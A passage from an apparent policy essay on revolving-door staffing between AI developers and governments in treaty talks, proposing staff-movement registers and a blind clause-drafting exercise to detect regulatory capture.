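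Governments could also rely less on outsiders by keeping the technical staff they have. Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, objected to the Tech Force partly because the Trump administration had already pushed thousands of technologists out of government. Replacements who leave after two years take their experience with them, and officials then have to go back to the companies for technical advice.

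### What data would show

Each government in treaty talks could publish a register of technical staff who join from a developer or leave for one. It would list their roles, dates, retained shares and recusals, along with the total number of staff, so that readers could see what proportion had moved. Researchers could then compare officials who later joined developers with colleagues who did the same work and stayed. If those who left became more lenient in their last year, the hope of a job would be a likely reason. If they were stricter throughout, as the securities lawyers were, long cooling-off periods might discourage good regulators.

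A drafting exercise would test shared assumptions more directly. Forty officials, half of them former developer staff, would each write a licensing clause from the same instructions. Reviewers who didn't know the officials' backgrounds would record which existing models each clause covered and how easily a company could avoid it. A lenient clause alone wouldn't prove harm, because an engineer might leave out a requirement that nobody could measure. It would be worrying, however, if former developer staff left more loopholes despite knowing more about the technology.

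Such an exercise could detect only large differences. If 12 of the 20 former developer staff exempted internal use of a model, compared with eight of the other 20, the gap could easily be due to chance. To detect smaller differences, governments would have to pool results from several countries. They could begin before treaty talks start, since the exercise needs no mandate or confidential data.
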